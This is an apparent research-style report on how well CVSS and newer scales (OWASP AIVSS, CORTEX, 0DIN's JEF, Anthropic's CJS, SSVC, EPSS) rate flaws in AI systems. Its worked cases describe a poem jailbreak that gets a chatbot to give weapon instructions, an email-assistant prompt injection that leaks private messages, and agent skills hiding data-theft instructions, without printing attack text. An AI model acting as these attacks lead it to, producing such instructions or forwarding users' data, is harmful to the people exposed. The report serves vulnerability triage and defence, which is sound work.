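Scorers could also disagree about User Interaction for this kind of flaw, although both sets of analysts chose None. Suppose an attacker's message has no effect until the inbox's owner asks the email assistant for a summary. One scorer might treat that request as ordinary use of the product and choose None, while another might compare it to opening a malicious file and choose Required. With Required, Microsoft's vector would score 8.2.

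Microsoft also answered the optional questions about factors that change over time. It recorded that nobody had shown working attack code, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. These answers lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but the databases display the higher base score.

### A jailbreak that scores 0.0, 5.3 or 7.5

An attacker using the poem that gets weapon instructions from Tern 2 works over the internet and needs no help from anyone else. Nothing confidential gets out, and the service keeps running. If the chatbot requires no account and the poem works reliably, the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/A:N, with Integrity still to be scored.

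| Integrity | Argument for this answer | Impact + exploitability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The poem alters no stored data, and the only person who sees the output is the one who asked for it | No impact | 0.0 |
| Low | The output is part of the system's data, and the attacker has changed some of it against the vendor's wishes | 1.41 + 3.89 | 5.3 |
| High | The attacker has overridden the rules that the vendor most wanted to protect | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 |

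"None" seems the closest fit for Integrity, which measures whether people can trust information, because nobody in this case receives false information that they rely on. Scoring it "High" means counting a broken rule as altered data, and by that standard almost any violation of a vendor's policy would be a serious loss of integrity.

The score can't reflect how dangerous the model's output is, whichever answer a scorer chooses. A poem that gets Tern 2 to write a rude limerick against its rules has the same vector as one that gets instructions for poison gas. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst-case impact, but deaths from poison gas don't fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability.

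Under the same specification, the base score reflects characteristics that are constant over time, which a hosted model may not have. Tern 2's developer updated it without announcing the change, so a score from before the update may not describe the updated chatbot.

### Which questions keep their meaning

The table compares the eight questions for the email assistant that forwards private messages and for the Tern 2 poem.

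| Metric | Email assistant | Tern 2 poem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | Clear: Network | Clear, but nearly every hosted chatbot gets the same answer |
| Attack Complexity | Unclear if the attack works only sometimes | Unclear for the same reason |
| Privileges Required | Clear: None, since anyone can send an email | Clear: None or Low, depending on whether users need an account |
| User Interaction | Debatable: the owner has to use the assistant | Clear: None, since the attacker is the user |
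| Scope | Debatable: the mailbox may or may not count as part of the assistant | Hardly applies, since the harm happens outside any computer |
| Confidentiality | Clear: private messages leak | Clear: None, unless the answer reveals private data |
| Integrity | Clear if the assistant can alter or send things | Three defensible answers |
| Availability | Clear: None | Clear: None |

A metric can be easy to score without being informative. If Tern 2 requires a free account, Privileges Required becomes Low and a score of 7.5 falls to 6.5, although anyone can create an account in a minute. Attack Vector makes little sense if the attacker has downloaded a model and runs it at home, because the attacker isn't accessing anyone else's system, either locally or remotely.

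Some existing CVSS guidance also applies to model flaws. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 treats it as unreasonable to assume a configuration with security features deliberately turned off, so a jailbreak that works only after a customer switches off Tern 2's optional filter shouldn't be scored as if the filter were off. The guide also allows several base scores for one vulnerability that affects different versions or platforms, so a poem that jailbreaks five companies' models could have five scores.

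### Success rates of 1% and 60%

If the poem scores 7.5 with Attack Complexity set to Low, it scores 5.9 with the metric set to High. The metric has no other values, and neither score depends on a measured success rate.

The number of attempts an attacker needs varies greatly. The table assumes that each attempt is independent and that the vendor doesn't block the attacker.

| Success rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
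| --- | --- |
| 60% | 4 |
| 35% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A scorer could choose Low for every row because the attacker only has to keep trying, and a program can easily make 299 attempts. Another could choose High for every row because the model's wording is partly random and the attacker can't control that. Either way, success rates of 1% and 60% get the same score.

A database could set its own cut-off, for example by using Low for rates of at least 50%. A fall from 51% to 49% would then lower the score by 1.6 points, but a further fall to 1% wouldn't change it. Tern 2's apparent improvement from 35% to 10% wouldn't change its score either.

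How much the success rate matters also depends on the attack. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can keep trying until one attempt works. Someone attacking an email assistant may get only one try per victim, but can send the same message to 10,000 people. At a success rate of 1%, about 100 of them would lose data.

Some exploits for ordinary software are unreliable too. For example, an exploit may work only if two parts of a program run in a particular order, and CVSS doesn't record whether that happens one time in ten or one in a thousand. But such cases are a small part of the CVE list, where Attack Complexity is nearly always Low. Attacks on flaws in a model's behaviour often succeed only some of the time, so the lack of a recorded success rate matters more often.

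### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in 2023, splitting the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers defences that the attacker has to get around. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control, including cases where the attack may need several tries. A jailbreak that sometimes fails fits Attack Requirements quite well, but the metric's only values are None and Present, so jailbreaks with success rates of 1% and 60% still get the same value.

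Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the values of User Interaction in version 4.0 as None, Passive and Active. Passive is meant for victims who do something ordinary without realising that it helps the attacker. Someone who asks an email assistant to summarise an inbox fits this description well.

Version 4.0 also removes Scope. Scorers instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any others that the attack affects. If Microsoft and the NVD had used version 4.0 for Copilot, they might still have disagreed about where Copilot ends. But readers could have seen which losses each assigned to Copilot and which to other systems, instead of inferring this from the Scope value.

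The new version also lets publishers record physical harm. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists safety among six supplemental metrics. Under the version 4.0 specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, these metrics describe a vulnerability without changing its score. A publisher could therefore mark the weapon instructions as a safety problem but would still have to publish a score of 0.0.

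Safety can affect the score in one other way, when an organisation that uses a product adjusts the published answers to suit its own circumstances. The organisation can then record that a loss of integrity or availability in an affected system could injure someone. A hospital might do this for an assistant that advises doctors. It's harder to see who would do it for Tern 2, because the people at risk from the poison gas aren't its customers.

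So the new version improves scoring more for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. The type of text a jailbreak produces still has no effect on the base score, and scorers must still decide whether breaking a content rule counts as a loss of integrity.

### Fifty-six attacks under four scales

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS on a larger set of cases. They chose eight attacks on language models from each of seven types:

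- jailbreaks by attackers who can see inside the model
- jailbreaks by attackers who can only send prompts
- prompt injections
- evasion attacks, which make small changes to a text so that a model misclassifies it
- extraction of training data or other private text
- membership inference attacks on training data
- poisoning and backdoors

They scored all 56 attacks with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five ratings from 1 to 10 for factors such as damage and reproducibility. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, and this study calculated those two values from 15 ratings. SSVC is a decision tree that an organisation uses to decide how urgently to act.

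| Scale | Results for the 56 attacks |
| --- | --- |
| DREAD | 5.6 to 8.0 out of 10 |
| CVSS 3.1 | 5.3 to 9.3 out of 10 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 1.9 to 4.9 |
| SSVC | "Immediate", the most urgent of four answers, for 47 attacks |

Four of the printed CVSS scores don't follow from their vectors. Applying the formula correctly gives a range of 3.7 to 9.3.

The study's conclusions depend on how much the answers vary within each type of attack. For DREAD and OWASP, Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is zero if all eight attacks have the same answer and one bit if the attacks split evenly between two answers.

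The researchers found that scores varied little between attacks. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient of variation below 10% in five of the seven attack types. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. All eight poisoning and backdoor attacks had the same values for User Interaction and all three kinds of damage. Only Attack Complexity seemed to the researchers to help tell attacks apart. They concluded that the existing scales are inadequate for attacks on language models.

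### Does low variation mean a bad scale?

Low variation in scores is weak evidence of a bad scale, because similar attacks may deserve similar scores. The eight evasion attacks all mislead text classifiers with small changes such as swapped letters or synonyms. Their CVSS answers differ only in Attack Complexity, so each scores either 7.5 or 5.9. Those scores could be right, and the study has no independent measure of each attack's harm to check them against.

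The study also has no comparison group of ordinary vulnerabilities. Attack Complexity is Low for 29 of its 56 attacks and High for 27, but it was Low for 94.3% of the 2024 CVE records in Dixit and colleagues' test. By the study's own standard, this metric works much better for attacks on language models than for software.

The scoring method may also have affected the variation. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) answered each question, and the researchers combined their answers. Averaging tends to reduce the spread of the DREAD and OWASP ratings, because one model's high rating offsets another's low one.

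The researchers also questioned the models when they doubted an answer. GPT-4o first said that jailbreaks with inside access affected only confidentiality. It changed its answer after the researchers asked whether the attacks target integrity, "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings". The answer to that question moves a jailbreak's score from 0.0 to 7.5, so the final vectors partly reflect the researchers' own view. In another case, GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, and the researchers asked for distinct ones, which increased the variation they were measuring.

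To check the method, they had the models score nine older CVE records. The CVSS vector matched the NVD's in seven cases, and 66 of the 68 individual answers were correct. That accuracy is suspiciously high, given that GPT-5, a newer model, got only 78.6% of answers right in Jafarikhah and colleagues' test. The nine scores had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced them from training data, which wasn't possible for the 56 new attacks.

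The study's own vectors provide better evidence against CVSS. One of the jailbreaks, PAIR, automatically searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training. Under CVSS, the models rated its effect on confidentiality Low and on integrity High. Under OWASP, the same models reversed the ratings, giving confidentiality 8 out of 10 and integrity 1 out of 10. The models apparently couldn't identify what kind of damage a jailbreak does, and the definitions didn't help.

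Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest improvements, including more than two levels of attack complexity and separate measures of misinformation, bias and lost trust. They also suggest including success rates and point out that a jailbreak may fail on one query but succeed over many. These proposals directly address the problems with the Tern 2 poem, and they would be worth considering even if the 56 scores had varied widely.

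### Scoring a path through a clinical system

CVSS may work better for whole systems than for single attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argued this in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* for a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They considered attackers who want to interfere with treatment, steal records or block access to them.

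For each goal they drew an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to it. A path has preconditions, such as taking over a user's account, followed by the attack itself. Each step gets an exploitability figure from the CVSS formula, usually borrowed from a CVE record for a similar attack. The figures combine by simple rules:

- If the attacker can choose between several ways of doing something, the easiest one counts, so the path takes the highest figure.
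- If the attacker has to complete several steps, the hardest one counts, so the path takes the lowest figure.
- Damage counts only once, at the end of the path.

One path uses prompt injection to interfere with treatment. The attacker can reach the model's input in five ways. The easiest, taking over a user's computer, has an exploitability of 3.89, and the others have 2.84, 2.84, 2.22 and 2.07. The injection itself also has 3.89, so the whole path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi set Integrity to High, and both Confidentiality and Availability to None, which adds 3.60 and gives a score of 7.5.

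The arithmetic is the same as for the highest of the three Tern 2 scores, but a rating of High makes sense here. A doctor may act on the false information in the altered advice, whereas the Tern 2 user asked for the forbidden text and isn't deceived by it.

Many of the study's attack paths score about 7.5, even when they involve quite different weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choices. Most paths start from the internet and need no special access, and every goal is rated High on one impact metric and None on the other two. They also started with a system that had no defences. They use the scores mainly to compare defences, and rely on the attack trees to show where each path could be broken.

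The differences between defences are larger.

| Defence against the prompt-injection path | Exploitability | Resulting score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Filters and other restrictions on prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Stronger protection of accounts, computers and connections | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Each score in the last column comes from adding the same impact of 3.60. Protecting only one of the five entry points helped little, because the attacker could use another. This is useful to an engineer with a limited budget, and a score for the injection alone wouldn't show it.

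The figures for defences are based on assumed CVSS values. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a prompt filter changes Attack Complexity from Low to High, but they don't measure how many injections it stops. A filter that cuts the injection success rate from 35% to 30% would therefore lower the score as much as one that cuts it to 0.1%.

The rule for combining steps also ignores that each step can fail. If a path has three steps that each work half the time, the attacker completes all three only one time in eight. Taking the lowest exploitability figure treats this path as no harder than a single step. Nagaraja and Bahsi also acknowledge that version 3.1 can't directly represent attacks that run up the cost of using a model or trap an agent in a loop, so they had to score these attacks approximately.

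### Harmful skills with scores below 3

AI agents can install skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code that tell the agent how to do a task. Some contain hidden instructions to steal data. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) had a language model read such packages and choose a CVSS 4.0 vector for each. A standard calculator then turned each vector into a score.

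Skills in the "data exposure" category scored 1.84 on average, and those in "supply chain" scored 2.30. Both averages are in the Low range, although the model's overall verdict on these categories was "suspicious". Hossain and colleagues attribute the gap to CVSS, which they argue was designed for flaws in code and has no metric for how easily a prompt can redirect an agent or how much worse a skill becomes when combined with others.

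That explanation is only partly convincing. If a skill makes an agent send private files to a stranger, the loss of confidentiality is High, and CVSS handles this well. The Copilot record scored 7.5 or 9.3 for a similar result. An average of 1.84 suggests that the model rated every impact metric None for many of the skills, perhaps because it found no harmful code. In that case, the low scores come more from the model's ratings than from the scale.

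The share of harmful skills this system detected ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which of four language models it used. The model reads a skill's files without running the skill, so it has to infer what would happen. Human scorers might have rated the same skills much higher.

CVSS also fits malicious skills poorly, because it rates how an attacker can exploit a weakness in a product, and a malicious skill is the attack itself. This makes some of the eight questions ambiguous. For User Interaction, a scorer has to decide whether installing the skill counts as helping the attacker. Antivirus companies don't usually give each virus a CVSS score, and a database of AI flaws may not need one for each malicious skill either.

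### How often human scorers disagree

Disagreement between scorers is not a fair reason to reject CVSS for AI flaws if they disagree just as much about ordinary software. The NVD has published comparisons of software companies' answers with its own. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025) compares eight answers for each of 29 vulnerabilities. The company and the NVD agreed on 183 of the 232 answers, or 78.9%.

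In one of the disagreements, over CVE-2022-28339, Trend Micro judged that the attacker needs an account with ordinary rights, while the NVD's analyst judged that no privileges are needed. Their other seven answers matched. The Stanford models also got this question, Privileges Required, wrong more often than any other, so it seems to be hard for both people and programs.

If the two sides had agreed on each answer independently 78.9% of the time, they would have produced identical vectors for only about 15% of the vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster in difficult records. The NVD's grading system allows for a good deal of disagreement, since a company needs to match only 70% of the NVD's answers to earn the middle of three grades, and 95% to earn the top one.

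These figures come from one company, which has an interest in how severe its own flaws look, so they don't give a general rate of disagreement. But they are a useful comparison for the programs that predict CVSS answers. GPT-5's average of 78.6% is almost the same as the agreement between Trend Micro and the NVD, though the vulnerabilities were different and GPT-5 had only the descriptions.

Microsoft and the NVD agreed on six of the eight metrics for the Copilot flaw, or 75%, which is close to the Trend Micro figure. Their scores differed by 1.8 points. Scores for flaws in ordinary software can differ more. In Feng and colleagues' study, the NVD's and Huntr's scores for the email-address bug were 4.6 points apart. So the disagreement about Copilot is no reason to treat prompt injections differently from other vulnerabilities.

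The scores for the Tern 2 poem range more widely, from 0.0 to 7.5, and for a different reason. The NVD and Huntr disagreed about whether to count a later takeover of the account, which a clear rule about follow-on attacks could settle. Trend Micro and the NVD disagreed about a fact that someone could check by testing the product. No test of Tern 2 would show whether forbidden text is a loss of integrity. FIRST could settle that question by publishing an example, as it did for the bug in Microsoft Word. Scorers would then at least be consistent, but they would still give the limerick and the poison gas the same score.

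Second scores have also become rarer since the NVD's cutback. A record like Copilot's would now usually show only the vendor's score of 9.3, so readers wouldn't know that another analyst might have chosen 7.5.

### Which AI flaws should get a CVSS score

A code bug in AI software should get a CVSS score in the usual way. For example, a library might run instructions hidden in a model file. The attacker needs no account but has to get someone to open the file, and can then read, change or delete whatever that person can. The vector is AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, which scores 7.8, the same as if the file were a document.

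A prompt injection should also get a score if it exposes data or lets an attacker act through a named product. The publisher should print the full vector and explain where it drew the line between the assistant and other systems, and whether it counted ordinary use as User Interaction. The success rate needs its own field because Attack Complexity doesn't record it. If two competent scorers disagree, publishing both vectors is more honest than averaging their scores. For the Copilot flaw, the average of 8.4 would match neither side's view.

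For a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, the CVSS field is best left empty. A score of 0.0 looks like a finding that the flaw is harmless, while 7.5 rates even mildly offensive text as severely as the theft of a company's data. CVE rules allow an empty field, and leaving it empty keeps arbitrary numbers out of the data that people use to train prediction models.

The exception is a jailbreak that sends output to someone other than the attacker or makes an agent take an action. If the same poem caused an AI medical assistant to give a doctor the wrong dose, there would be a real loss of integrity and the usual questions would apply. To rank the remaining jailbreaks, a database needs a scale that accounts for what the text would enable someone to do.

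## Severity scales made or adapted for AI systems

The people running a database that leaves the CVSS field empty for the Tern 2 poem still have to decide whether to deal with it before or after the next report. Several organisations have published scales that could help, either by building on a CVSS score or by replacing it. Ordinary software security also has one method for deciding how soon to act and another for estimating how likely an attack is, though neither measures severity.

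### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, which plan, use tools and act with little supervision. The project announced version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion described it as the current version in mid-2026.

AIVSS assumes that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection. In a passive reporting tool, the bug exposes data. In an agent, the same bug could end with the agent reading the data, interpreting it and emailing it to a competitor. The score therefore starts from CVSS and adds an "uplift" for the agent:

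uplift = (10 − base) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base is a CVSS 4.0 score. The factor total comes from ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has powerful tools, such as cloud accounts or databases |
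| Language | It takes only structured input | Ordinary-language prompts drive its plans and tools |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input always has the same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts from one session to the next |
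| Identity | It always uses one account | It can take on other roles or cross between customers |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | It can't change itself | It can alter its tools, or write and run code |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents consist only of sentences, so an attacker can copy a demonstration with almost no work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

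### Rescoring the Copilot flaw

Microsoft scored the prompt injection in 365 Copilot at 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, which OWASP doesn't accept as an input. This example assumes that version 4.0 would also give 9.3. A scorer might give an office assistant 1 each for language, context and non-determinism, 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, opacity and persistence, and 0 for the rest, for a factor total of 5.0.

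| Assumptions | Before rounding | AIVSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten factors at 0 | 9.3 + 0 | 9.3 |
| Factor total 5.0, no known exploit | 9.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.50 | 9.5 |
| Factor total 5.0, proof of concept | 9.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 | 9.6 |
| All ten factors at 1, active attacks | 9.3 + 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Factor total 5.0, proof of concept, partial defences | 9.64 × 0.83 | 8.0 |
| Factor total 5.0, proof of concept, strong defences | 9.64 × 0.67 | 6.5 |

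Without defences, the score is Critical whatever the ten answers are, and OWASP tells users to treat all scores in the same severity band as equivalent, so the answers make almost no difference. The mitigation factor, a single judgement with three possible answers, has a far larger effect than the other ten combined. Strong defences reduce even a 10 to 6.7, so a strongly defended flaw can never rank above Medium.

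The factors matter more when the base score is lower. Carrying the NVD's answers for Copilot over to version 4.0 gives a base score of 8.7, which is High. Full marks for language and non-determinism are then enough to make the flaw Critical, and many agents built on language models would get full marks on both.

OWASP's ten worked examples follow this pattern. Their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP writes that the uplift can substantially change the order of a list of flaws, but only one pair in the examples changes places. A failure that spreads from one agent to others rises from 7.1 to 9.4, just above a deepfake extortion that rises from 7.4 to 9.3.

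When the base score is low, small disagreements between scorers can change the severity level. In the example with a base of 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until its answers become inaccurate. The AIVSS score is 7.1 (High), but half a point less on any one factor would make it 6.7 (Medium). The base score is also doubtful. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but in CVSS this metric is about people other than the attacker.

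It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. OWASP defines them as properties of the agent, but two of the examples score the attack. In the example of a compromised software library, Language scores 0 because the attack is in code, regardless of how the agent takes instructions. In the deepfake example, Opacity scores 1 because the deception is hard to detect, although the factor is supposed to measure whether people can trace the agent's decisions. Two scorers could therefore reach different but defensible totals, one by following the definitions and the other by following the examples.

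AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of the Tern 2 poem. The rude limerick and the poison gas both score 3.4 if the base score is 0.0 and the chatbot's factor total is 3.5.

If the uplift is much larger than the base, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the underlying bug. The ten separate answers can be more useful than the total because an engineer can see from them which restriction would help most.

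### Scores that change over time

Fazelnia and colleagues, who proposed the 15-field record for AI vulnerabilities, don't offer a finished severity scale. Their example entry has a severity of 9.0, with only a short explanation and no formula. They suggest two directions for future work.

One option is to rescore flaws regularly as the model changes. Automated tools would repeat the tests and change the score after a significant shift. Fazelnia and colleagues note that somebody would have to decide how often to rescore, keep the scores stable enough to plan around, and pay for the computing.

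The number of trials needed depends on how small a change the tests should detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the poem's success rate from 35% to 10%, a tester needs about 50 trials before the update and 50 after. For a database of 1,000 flaws, a monthly retest would take 50,000 trials. If any difference with a p-value below 0.05 counted as significant, up to 50 scores could change every month by chance. A second test before changing each score would remove most of these false alarms.

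The other approach is to measure effects specific to AI. Fazelnia and colleagues mention susceptibility to poisoned training data, resistance to attacks that reconstruct that data, sensitivity to slightly altered inputs and performance on unfamiliar data. They expect these to be hard to measure consistently across different uses. Another difficulty is that all four are properties of a model. These properties could help a company choose between Tern 2 and Heron 5, but a database also has to rank two flaws in the same model.

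### CORTEX's composite score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted AI failures into 29 groups, using more than 1,200 records from the AI Incident Database, and scored each group from 0 to 1. The score combines likelihood and impact with five ratings of the setting in which people use the system:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the social sensitivity of the use, G the level of governance, T the technical exposure, E the exposure of the setting and R the risk left after defences. U combines likelihood (0 to 5) and impact (1 to 5), and the published values fit this formula:

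U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

Muhammad and colleagues want the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact to stand out, but this curve flattens at the top. Raising the product of the two from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The five ratings of the setting contribute 0.4375 to the score of any flaw in a general-purpose chatbot, so two groups of failure score 0.438 even though their likelihood is zero. The highest possible score is 0.770, so no flaw in such a chatbot can be Critical, which starts at 0.85. Prompt injection, leaks of personal information, deepfakes and three other groups all score 0.756. With the paper's default ratings for a medical diagnostic assistant, prompt injection would score 0.881 and be Critical.

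That difference makes sense, but some of the ratings are odd. G is higher for an organisation with externally audited AI policies than for one that has only documented its processes, so better governance can raise the risk score.

CORTEX suits a company comparing broad risks across its systems. It works less well for individual reports, because its likelihood score depends on how often similar incidents appear in the AI Incident Database. A new kind of flaw would start with a likelihood score near zero, even if it were easy to exploit.

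### Scales for jailbreaks

The simplest way to grade a jailbreak is to grade how harmful the resulting answer is. Perel (2025) used a five-point scale in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, from mildly inappropriate (1) to extremely harmful (5). Such a scale quickly separates minor harms from serious ones, but it needs a clear rule for refusals. The paper gives refusals no rating in one place and 0 in another, yet it reports an average of 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a type of attack that never worked against it. Its averages of 1.96 for Gemini and 2.16 for GPT-4o mini are hard to interpret without knowing how refusals were scored.

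Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI scores the technique instead of a single answer. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. 0DIN counts at most six vendors and 15 models, and sets the subject term to 0 if the technique can't be adapted to other subjects. Quality is the average score of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a quality of 0.8, scores 6.95.

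0DIN has standard tests of answer quality for five subjects: methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. For the dangerous substances, a program checks whether the answer contains the expected technical details. For the book, it measures how much of the text the model has copied. To qualify for a bounty, a technique must score at least 80% on the book or 70% on any other subject. It must also work on at least one model that isn't from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because 0DIN found those companies' models too willing to break the rules.

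The formula gives every subject equal weight, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the answer is. Suppose the poem gets poison gas instructions of 80% quality from Tern 2 but fails on the other 14 models and on every other subject. It scores 2.9. A trick that gets all 15 models to copy out Harry Potter with the same quality, and does nothing else, scores 6.4. That ranking may suit a programme looking for widespread weaknesses in safety training, but not someone trying to prevent deaths. The formula also leaves out the success rate.

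Even so, JEF has had more practical use than most of these scales. 0DIN uses it to sort hundreds of submissions a month and has added seven scoring attributes for kinds of harm that the original tests missed.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) comes closest to measuring what a jailbreak enables someone to do, though only for cyberattacks. Anthropic published it in mid-2026, when it made its model Claude Fable 5 available again. Scorers rate four things:

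- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about the technique

The four ratings add up to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is CJS-0 regardless of its other ratings. Scorers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to repeat an SQL injection from common tutorials is CJS-0.

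The severity level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious bug in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the bug, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Now that every scanner detects Log4Shell, the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. So a record needs to include the date it was scored, and somebody has to keep track of what other tools can do.

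Publishing a record in a public database could raise the severity printed in it, because the scale rates how easily attackers could learn the technique. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, and one that is already public gets the maximum score.

### Microsoft's severity tables

Instead of using a formula, a company can publish a table that gives a severity level for each type of flaw. Microsoft has long had such a table, called the bug bar, for ordinary software. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement for machine learning, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the bug bar to new kinds of flaw in the company's AI products.

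Microsoft now has separate classifications for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and for harmful AI-generated content. This avoids having to decide whether harmful text, such as a recipe for poison gas, counts as a loss of integrity. Its analysts use the security tables as guidelines and also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

A company's severity table is quick to use, and researchers can see from it in advance how the company is likely to treat a report. But its levels reflect that company's products and priorities, so people who run a public database can't assume that "Critical" means the same thing at another company.

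### A decision or a probability instead of a severity score

With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation follows a decision tree to decide how soon to act. Two organisations can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw if, for example, one uses the affected product in a hospital and the other uses it in a test laboratory.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US government agencies to set priorities in a similar way, by fixing high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and putting off lower-risk ones. Some fixes can wait until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The security company Securin points out that agencies can use a CVE record and related data to answer three of the order's four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate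 the attack and how much control it gives them. For the fourth, agencies have to determine themselves whether the affected system is reachable from the internet.

The answers to these questions would rarely differ between jailbreaks of a public chatbot. The chatbot is always reachable, a program can nearly always send the prompt, and the attacker gains no control of a computer. Only the answers about current attacks would vary, and they would come mainly from the developer's logs. This similarity may partly explain why 47 of the 56 attacks in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study were rated "Immediate". The method suits an email assistant better, because the company using the assistant knows whose messages it can read and whether it can send any. OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for agents, to use alongside AIVSS.

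The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that EPSS uses more than 1,400 features of each vulnerability, together with attack data from companies and organisations that monitor internet traffic. According to the same article, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work a CVSS-based strategy requires.

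An equivalent for model flaws would need three kinds of data:

1. A shared identifier for each flaw, so that different companies' observations can be combined.
2. A way to recognise attempts to use the flaw, even if the attacker rewords the prompt.
3. Records of real attempts against many flaws, including flaws that nobody tried to use.

Model developers hold most of these records, in private conversations that they may be unable or unwilling to share. Jailbreaking a downloaded model at home may leave no record at all. A prompt injection with a CVE identifier can already get an EPSS estimate, but traffic monitors may miss the attack if it is a sentence in an email. For now, database maintainers could at least ask developers whether they have seen a flaw exploited, and record the date of the answer.

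### Who can supply the answers, and would they agree?

| Method | What it rates | Who can supply the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIVSS | A flaw in a particular agent | The organisation running the agent |
| CORTEX | A group of flaws in a type of setting | A risk manager or auditor |
| JEF | A jailbreak technique across many models | Anyone with access to the models |
| CJS | A jailbreak's value for cyberattacks | Security experts who know the current tools |
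| Microsoft's tables | A type of flaw | Microsoft's analysts |
| SSVC | How soon one organisation should act | That organisation, with data about attacks |
| EPSS | The chance of an attack within 30 days | Organisations that observe attacks |

A public database could calculate JEF scores itself, but it couldn't publish a single AIVSS score for a flaw in a widely used agent, because customers give the agent different tools and permissions. It could publish the CVSS base score and let each customer add the ten AIVSS factors, but Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never made the equivalent adjustments to CVSS scores.

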